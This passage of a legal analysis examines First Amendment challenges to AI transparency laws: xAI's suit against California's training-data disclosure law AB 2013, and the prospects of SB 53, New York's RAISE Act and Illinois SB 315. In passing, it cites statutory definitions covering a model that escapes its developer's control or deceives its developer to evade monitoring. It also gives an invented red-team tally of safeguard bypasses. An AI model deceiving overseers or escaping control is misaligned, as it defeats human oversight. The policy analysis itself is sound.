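xAI set out its broader theory in a brief supporting the drug makers' petition to the Supreme Court against Oregon. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a company's decision to stay silent about facts as well as opinions. Its particular mix of training data gives Grok an advantage, and it would lose that advantage if rivals learned what was in the mix. This is a good commercial reason for silence, but it fits the trade-secret claim better than the speech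 claim. In *Zauderer*, Justice White thought a seller's interest in withholding facts about his own services was minimal, and he did not suggest that it grows when the facts are valuable.

### Judge Bernal's order

On March 4, 2026, U.S. District Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California refused the injunction. He first asked whether the summaries are commercial speech, since otherwise strict scrutiny would apply. Although a training-data summary does not propose a sale, Judge Koh had treated reports in the Oregon case as commercial if they give buyers information about actual or potential transactions, and Bernal thought AB 2013 did "precisely" that. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data, and Bernal saw nothing political in disclosing this.

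Bernal also rejected xAI's claim about viewpoint. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not the statute. Some users might avoid a model because they suspect its data is politically biased, and Bernal thought consumers were entitled to choose on that basis.

The judge then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 has even less to do with such advertising than earlier cases did. By his account, xAI itself had proposed *Zauderer*. He also wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

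That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. In its 2019 ruling on cell-phone radiation notices, the appeals court held that *Zauderer* can apply even when the state is not trying to prevent deception, and a California trial judge normally has to follow such a ruling. Koh also did not apply *Zauderer*, but this made no practical difference because she found that Oregon's law passed the harder test. Bernal reached no such firm conclusion, so his choice of test did matter.

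Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and was not persuaded by xAI's argument that the information had no evident value to consumers. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from a description of its data. But he added that later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use, or that California had required more than it needed. He therefore found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

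This makes the order a weaker victory for California than it appears. xAI had to show that it would probably win, so the thin record counted against xAI. At trial California will have to justify the law with evidence that addresses a tension in the statute. If a summary as general as OpenAI's is enough, the burden is light, but Bernal's medical user may learn only that the data included public material. Requiring enough detail to answer that user's question would let xAI argue more plausibly that the summary gives away something valuable. Oregon's short list of reasons for a price increase had the same problem.

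### What the parties argue on appeal

xAI appealed in the spring and called the order "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It wants strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, answers xAI's main points in turn.

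xAI argues that a summary proposes no transaction and that a company with no wish to publish it has no economic motive for speaking. The nonprofit replies that drug makers have no wish to publish side effects either, and that courts regularly treat such disclosures as commercial. xAI also tries to distinguish the Oregon law, under which manufacturers report to a state agency, from AB 2013, under which developers publish on their own websites. The difference is real, but Oregon's agency posts the reports online, so it affects who publishes the information more than who reads it.

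xAI's other comparison is with the social media law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Here xAI points to the two topics about purposes. A developer that says why it removed certain material from its data may reveal what it thinks a model should not learn. The nonprofit sees no controversy in why developers clean data. That is true of duplicates and broken files but less obviously true of a developer that filtered out political extremism. Even so, AB 2013 lets the developer describe its reasons in its own words, while the platforms had to use the state's categories.

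Bias is a more awkward subject for California than Bernal's order suggests. The nonprofit quotes a state senate analysis saying that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases", so a labor federation was not the only source of the idea. The nonprofit argues that bias here means a technical defect, such as a traffic model misjudging weekends because it was trained on weekday commutes. Engineers do use the word that way, but the word does not appear in the statute, and California has little reason to make it central to its defense.

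Both sides cite the conflict-minerals case. xAI uses it in its Supreme Court brief to argue that *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertisements. That overstates the decision, because the D.C. Circuit had already held in the meat-label case that the *Zauderer* test does not require deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites the conflict-minerals decision only in passing, to support the state's interest in informed markets, and relies more on the meat-label and share-buyback rulings.

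xAI also argues that intermediate scrutiny was never meant for compelled speech. The Supreme Court developed it for laws that restrict advertising, and a law that makes a silent company speak is, on this view, not regulating commercial speech at all. A Ninth Circuit panel could hardly accept the argument, because Koh and, more recently, Judge Nguyen in the climate case both applied intermediate scrutiny to compelled reports.

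A harder objection to answer is that Koh's approach is circular. It treats a disclosure as commercial speech if consumers could use the information. That same usefulness gives the state its substantial interest, and publishing the information obviously serves that interest, so one observation satisfies most of the test. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the November argument where the state's power to demand information ends.

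In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models. The state wants the court to apply the lenient test and says xAI has not identified any particular trade secret it would have to reveal. In its September reply, xAI said that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

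The groups supporting California mostly add reasons why the public needs the information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about products, and says people need this information both as consumers and as citizens. People may well need it as citizens, but that does not help show that the speech is commercial. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the nonprofit's brief by one of the groups that joined it, says that xAI has already complied with AB 2013 without apparent harm to its business.

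The nonprofit also lists public health, privacy and the prevention of child sexual abuse among the state's interests. Researchers have found abuse images in several well-known training datasets. A parent would want to know whether a chatbot's developer used one of them, but a summary that mentions only "public internet data" would not tell her. California has a stronger defense if it claims only to inform consumers, because a court may ask for evidence that the summaries serve any larger goal.

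### Where the case stands

The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28, 2026. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court until the appeal ends, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

Bernal relied heavily on Koh's opinion, which the drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review. A ruling against that opinion could unsettle xAI v. Bonta, so Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued that AB 2013 is also valid under older Ninth Circuit decisions, including the one on cell phones.

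### Training data compared with emissions

The parties finished their briefs two months before the climate ruling, so neither side could address it. On the whole, the ruling helps California. Nguyen treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they state facts about its operations that matter to investors. A training-data summary also describes what a company has already done, and it is linked more directly to a transaction. An investor has to work out what emissions might mean for future profits, whereas a user comparing two chatbots is choosing the product the summary describes.

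California can also use the ruling to answer Forrest's question. Nguyen excluded supply-chain emissions reports from commercial speech because they concern other people's conduct, so the Ninth Circuit recognizes a limit, though it is hard to say exactly where it falls.

That limit could be a problem for some of the twelve topics, because developers often train on data that other people created or collected. The pump maker knows how many emails it used and when customers sent them, just as it knows how much fuel its factory burned. It may know almost nothing about the data used to train the model it downloaded. If AB 2013 requires it to describe that data, the duty begins to resemble reporting a supplier's emissions. xAI raised the question of systems that others developed, but Bernal declined to answer it because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems.

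Data that a developer gathers from the web falls somewhere between these cases. Other people wrote it, and the developer may be unable to identify every owner or find every piece of personal information. But the developer held the data and can examine whatever it kept, while the pump maker cannot watch customers run their pumps. The law also accepts ranges and general descriptions, so a developer can truthfully report "millions of public web pages, some of them under copyright" without tracing each page.

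To defend emissions reporting, California could cite studies in which reporting reduced emissions, but Bernal had only common sense to support his view that training-data summaries are useful. A competitor can learn very little from a total in tons, but might learn a good deal from a list of data sources. Both differences matter more under intermediate scrutiny than under *Zauderer*.

### Why a win would not settle the status of risk reports

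If the Ninth Circuit affirms, it may hold only that xAI has not yet shown it is likely to succeed. Even a broader ruling for California would rest on features that many risk reports lack. The state defends AB 2013 as a requirement to disclose facts about a product, and Bernal stressed that the law is not meant to influence what models say.

A law can require a developer to report facts or make predictions about the same subject. A developer can report from its records that its training data included chemistry papers. If a law required it to report how much those papers raise the chance that the model will help someone make a weapon, it would have to predict what future users will try and how well its safeguards will work. That requirement would be closer to the climate-risk report that Nguyen found probably unconstitutional. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly think a duty to name training-data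 sources is easier to defend than a duty to assess possible bias in the data.

A loss for California could have wider effects than a win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that laws on AI risk, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would also be in danger if the court decided that a disclosure is commercial speech only when it proposes a sale. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague, or that it takes trade secrets, would threaten them less. Even xAI leaves some room for laws about danger, accepting in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief that *Zauderer* may cover health and safety warnings because of their long history. However, a warning about a known hazard is usually much shorter and more certain than a developer's assessment of a new one.

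## What the rulings mean for laws that require AI risk assessments

Three states require the largest AI developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe and to publish summaries of the results. No appeals court has ruled on these laws. The earlier cases suggest that a state can probably make a developer report facts about its own models, but they leave real doubt about whether it can make the developer publish a judgment of how dangerous those models are. All three laws require both.

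### Three laws on one template

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. New York rewrote its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the same core template. Illinois also requires annual audits by an independent third party, starting in January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

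SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which train such models and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways this could happen: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *An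 Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains a nearly identical definition.

### Four kinds of duty

A disclosure law can require a company to report past facts, describe its own procedures, judge a risk, or repeat words that the state has written. The AI laws require the first three.

Requirements to report past facts are the easiest to defend. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a short report that lists the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These items resemble the data on emissions from a company's own operations that the Ninth Circuit let California collect in *Sanchez*, and they are much less sensitive than the training-data summaries under AB 2013.

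Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deciding whether deception meets that standard takes judgment. Since the 1970s, federal law has required makers of consumer products to tell a safety agency about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and this tradition helps the states' case after *Chiles*.

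The duty to describe procedures is broader. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it keeps outsiders from stealing unreleased models. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and New York wants it described "in detail". The closest rulings in favor of such a duty concern share buybacks and Oregon drug prices, where companies had to explain their own decisions. A developer would cite *X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit thought that describing a policy on hate speech revealed a political opinion. That comparison is weaker for AI frameworks because people disagree far more about what counts as hate speech than about what counts as a nuclear weapon.

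SB 53 also goes further than the social media law by requiring large AI developers to write a framework, implement it and comply with it. The social media law let platforms have no policy at all. California could argue that the duty to have safety procedures regulates conduct and only the duty to publish them regulates speech. The distinction is sound, but that argument rarely succeeds at the Supreme Court.

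The duty to judge risk is the most exposed to legal challenge. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results for any model it releases. For models it uses internally, it must send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these stay confidential. The closest precedent is the ruling against SB 261, California's climate-risk law. The next closest is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online businesses assess risks to children.

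None of the three laws prescribes the wording developers must use to describe risk, so the objection that defeated the conflict-minerals label mostly does not apply. For example, a developer whose tests are inconclusive can say so.

### A biological-weapons assessment from test to summary

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual revenue is about to release a new model (all figures in this example are invented). In its framework, the developer promised extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help a person with ordinary scientific training build a biological weapon, so its safety team runs three tests.

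The team first asks the model 200 questions about solving problems in a laboratory. The model answers 62 percent correctly, compared with an average of 45 percent for human specialists. Next, 80 volunteers plan a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Independent graders give the group with the model an average of 51 points out of 100 and the other group 34. Finally, testers make 1,000 attempts to get forbidden information past the model's safeguards, and four succeed.

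These results do not establish whether the model is dangerous. The company still has to judge whether a 17-point gain on a harmless task means significant help with a real weapon, who might seek that help, and whether safeguards that stopped 996 attempts would stop a group that kept trying for months. It concludes that the model crosses its threshold but that the remaining risk is low with the safeguards in place.

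California requires the company to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day it releases the model. The company can include the summary in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Because the company can redact trade secrets, a trade-secret objection would be weaker here than the one xAI raised against AB 2013.

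SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. As in *Omnicare*, a court could find the summary misleading if the company wrote that the risk was low while hiding a fourth test that suggested otherwise.

### The developer's case

A developer challenging this duty would compare the summary with an SB 261 report, because both require predictions. The AI developer has to predict what strangers will attempt and how well its safeguards will work. It could also use Judge Nguyen's reasoning about supply-chain emissions, because a biological attack would be the act of a third party it does not know.

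The developer could add that the subject is contested, since experts disagree about how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person can find in textbooks, and about whether laboratory skill is the greater obstacle. Scientific disagreement was enough to defeat the cancer warning for glyphosate. Sokhansanj and Arnold also suspect that judges are informally more cautious about disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, as a summary about biological weapons plainly does, than about those that explain how it works.

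Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass death would surely be a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the state had less restrictive alternatives. Nguyen thought California could have encouraged voluntary climate reports, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major AI developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The state could also test models itself or regulate them directly.

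Confidential reporting would be the hardest alternative for California to argue against, because the legislature has already chosen it for internal models. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists that choice among the amendments to the bill. California would have to explain what the public gains from seeing the summary that it would not gain if only an agency read it. The state could answer that outside scientists may find mistakes that a small agency would miss, but it would need evidence for that claim.

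The challenge is weakest when it treats the whole summary as a prediction, because the 17-point gain and the four successful attempts are results the company recorded about its own product. Nguyen's objection that SB 261 demanded value judgments also applies poorly to SB 53, which requires a developer to report what it assessed, what it found and what it did. A developer that considers fears about AI and weapons exaggerated can say so in its summary.

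The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* is less similar to laws requiring AI risk assessments than it first appears. It required businesses to decide which content might harm children, and Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that labeling other people's speech as harmful raises concerns about censorship. A developer can test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen without judging anyone's opinions.

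### The state's case

California would describe the summary as a test report on a product. The developer built the model, ran the tests and knows far more about the results than its customers do. According to WilmerHale, Nguyen approved of emissions reports because they are factual and tied to a company's own operations, and the test results have both features.

SB 53 also requires the summary when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A drug company choosing a model for its laboratories might want to know whether its staff could misuse the model, or whether the safeguards block legitimate research. Judge Bernal treated training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and he could treat SB 53's summaries the same way.

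The state has a good argument that testing an AI model differs from estimating supply-chain emissions. Those emissions depend partly on customers' behavior, such as how long they run a garden pump, whereas a test of how much a model helps a group of volunteers measures the model itself. Similarly, a lock maker can report how long its lock resists a drill without predicting how many burglars will try to break it.

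The state's case is weakest on the link between the required disclosures and a sale. Few people choose a chatbot because it is less useful to terrorists, and most people killed in an attack would not be the developer's customers. SB 53's findings mention consumers but emphasize public safety and public trust much more. The statute also covers models that developers give away. A judge could find the connection "too attenuated", as Nguyen did with supply-chain emissions and investors.

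A requirement to disclose the company's conclusion is also harder to defend than a requirement to disclose its test results. "The remaining risk is low" is a forecast. California could present it as a record of a past decision, because the safety team did reach that conclusion on a particular day. Judge Koh similarly treated a drug maker's reasons for a price increase as historical fact. However, Nguyen did not treat SB 261 reports as a history of what managers believed, and almost any opinion can be rewritten as a statement that someone held it.

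Under current precedent, a requirement to disclose test results would probably survive if a court accepted that the results matter to buyers. A requirement to disclose a conclusion about remaining risk has closer to an even chance. A court could rule on the two separately, since SB 53 expressly makes its provisions severable and lists the assessments and their results as separate items. But Nguyen did not divide SB 261 in this way, so California cannot rely on a court doing so for SB 53.

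### Harm to the company and harm to the public

Risk factors and climate-risk reports describe risks to the company, while AI risk summaries describe the harm its product might do to others. SB 53 makes this distinction explicit by excluding losses in equity value from property damage. A model failure that erased $50 billion of its developer's market value but caused no other harm would not be a catastrophe under the statute.

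Because the law excludes investors' losses, states cannot easily defend it as protecting investors, which is the usual defense of securities disclosure, and they cannot rely on the long history of investor disclosure. The exclusion also brings back the problem of blame, because a developer that reports a weapons risk describes itself as a possible contributor to mass murder, whereas a pump maker that reports a flood risk describes itself as a possible victim. Nguyen noted in the emissions case that no company had to accept culpability, but a developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk summary comes close to requiring it.

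AI developers also have less to gain from these reports than public companies do from disclosing risk factors. Risk factors help companies defend against shareholder suits, but SB 53 offers developers no similar protection against suits by people injured by an AI model. Lawyers in those suits could cite the summary as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. AI developers may therefore have more reason to sue over the reporting requirement.

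In other respects, public harm strengthens the state's position. Protecting lives is a stronger interest than informing investors, and in *NIFLA* Justice Thomas did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings. Nguyen compared emissions totals to a product warning, and a report on what a model can do is much closer to one.

Some product warnings protect people other than the buyer. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a Vermont law that required labels on lamps and other products containing mercury. The labels told buyers about the mercury and how to dispose of the product, but much of the benefit went to people who might otherwise drink contaminated water. The court applied *Zauderer* even though the state was mainly trying to prevent pollution. The ruling binds federal trial courts in New York, where developers would probably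 challenge the RAISE Act. However, nobody disputed that the lamps contained mercury, so the case is less useful as precedent for requiring disclosure of a disputed forecast.

An AI developer also knows more about its model's risks than the companies covered by SB 261 knew about their climate risks. A pump maker, for example, has no special insight into rivers or future carbon taxes, and an investor could hire a better forecaster. The developer can test its model before anyone else has access to it. If disclosure is meant to correct an imbalance of information, the case for requiring it is stronger here, because the imbalance is much greater.

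### What legislators can do

Sokhansanj and Arnold published their advice to legislators five months before *Sanchez*. They recommended asking for facts, connecting disclosures to AI products and how people use them, and not making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Nguyen's objections to SB 261 fit that advice well.

Legislators can follow the advice by requiring developers to publish only assessments they have already made. The published statement is then closer to a record of past events, and the developer does not have to come up with an opinion for the state. SB 53 partly does this by requiring summaries of assessments conducted under the developer's own framework. But a law that relied entirely on existing assessments would reward a company that never tested anything. Legislators can reduce that problem by separately requiring tests and defending that requirement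 as a regulation of conduct.

A law that lets developers choose their own wording and methods is the easiest to defend, but it makes their reports harder to compare. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that published policies differ considerably. Some emphasize dangers in particular fields instead of catastrophic risk alone, and xAI and the startup Magic rely on numerical benchmarks more than most. In SB 53, the legislature found a need for "standardized" reporting but let each developer set its own thresholds. A challenger could argue that the law fails intermediate scrutiny because reports nobody can compare do not directly advance the state's aim.

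Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, a small step toward comparability that standardizes the format but not the conclusions. A state could go further by requiring a few basic facts about each test, such as how many people took part, what help they received and whether outsiders checked the results. In the invented example, readers would then learn that 80 volunteers took part and that the gain was 17 points, and they could disagree with the company about what the gain meant. This requirement would give the public much of the useful information and make the state less dependent on the company's forecast.

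Limiting reports to a developer's own models also helps, because it avoids some of the difficulty with supply chains. SB 53 counts the computing power the developer itself used, so the garden-pump maker that fine-tuned a downloaded model would probably fall outside it. A developer still has to think about what users might do, but it can at least test the product they would use.

### Building a record that disclosure works

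SB 53 followed an unusually deliberate process. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have regulated developers' safety practices more directly, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and State Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 in July to reflect it. The law adopts key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The statute's findings cite both the report and testimony from legislative hearings.

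The report gives California useful evidence of a problem to solve. It recounts how tobacco and oil companies knew more about the dangers of their products than the public did, and it finds that evidence of AI's potential to help with biological and other weapons grew after the March 2025 draft. The SEC lacked such evidence of a problem when it lost the buyback case.

The evidence that publication reduces catastrophic risk is much weaker. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew, which shows why disclosure might be valuable, but not that a summary in a system card will make a biological attack less likely. Nobody can measure the effect of AI laws the way researchers measured the effect of emissions reporting, because biological attacks are so rare that their number might be the same for decades whether or not a law works.

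States could measure more immediate effects instead. Researchers could compare how often developers tested their models before and after the laws took effect, count the errors that outside experts find in published summaries, and ask business customers and insurers whether they use the summaries. If outside experts found a serious flaw in a developer's biological tests and the developer fixed it before releasing its next model, that example would help California more than another general statement about transparency.

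Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report with anonymized information about safety incidents. New York's reports begin a year later. These reports will help show whether the danger is real, but they will provide little evidence of whether public risk summaries reduce it. Legislatures would need to commission separate research on that question.

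A state can also make its law easier to defend by claiming a more modest goal for it, as Oregon did with drug prices. One of SB 53's findings refers to giving the government and the public timely and accurate information. California's lawyers would be wise to rely on that goal first, although a court that applied strict scrutiny might not find it compelling enough.

### Who would sue and who would defend

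The most likely plaintiff is xAI, which has already sued over AB 2013. Its safety policy might weaken its case somewhat, because a company that relies heavily on numerical benchmarks would struggle to argue that its summary is mostly opinion.

Other developers have supported these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade website, reports without official confirmation that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill and that TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it. Companies that already publish risk assessments lose little when a law makes their competitors do the same. Their support does not prevent a lawsuit, because a trade group can sue if the law affects just one of its members. Business groups brought most of the cases on buybacks, drug prices and climate reports.

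In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds. The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which is difficult when the law also requires routine disclosures such as release dates and supported languages. A well-advised developer would probably challenge only the public risk summary, just as the manufacturers targeted the conflict-minerals label.

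State attorneys general would defend the laws. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. The same office is defending AB 2013, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes its argument that transparency is an important governmental interest. The SEC's retreat on climate disclosure shows that a government can change its position. A state attorney general cannot repeal a statute but can settle a challenge to it, as California did with X Corp.

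Supporters could ask to join a case as a precaution, but they might not be able to continue it alone. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure could not appeal when state officials declined to do so. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 would probably have the same problem.

Courts could also rule differently on the three laws. *Sanchez* binds federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois. Illinois may have a harder time defending its law because of *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), in which the Seventh Circuit struck down the state's requirement for a sticker marked "18" on sexually explicit video games. The court considered the label a subjective and controversial message. An AI developer would argue that its forecast is similar, and the state would reply that the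 developer chooses its own words and can publish test results.

Even an unsuccessful challenge could disrupt these laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at the nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California in the AB 2013 case, told Transformer that repeated requests for preliminary injunctions could make disclosure duties stop and restart unpredictably. Developers release new models every few months, so a year-long pause could leave several models without a public risk summary.

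### The executive order and Congress

President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, eleven months before *Sanchez*. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order's main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal funding for broadband. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

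An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or improperly regulates interstate commerce. The department would be poorly placed to bring a free-speech claim, since those rights belong to the developers, but it could file a brief supporting a developer's suit. The threat to broadband funding might be more effective, because a state could lose money even if its law is constitutional.

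Congress has more power to displace the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan June 2026 draft that would, for three years, block state laws targeting AI model development. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A July bill summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) would require reports on each new model's capabilities and risk assessments, and annual independent audits.

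A federal statute would solve the problem of differing state rules, but the First Amendment limits Congress too. If California cannot make a developer publish a summary of its judgment of biological risk under SB 53, the developer could raise the same objection to a federal law that required one.
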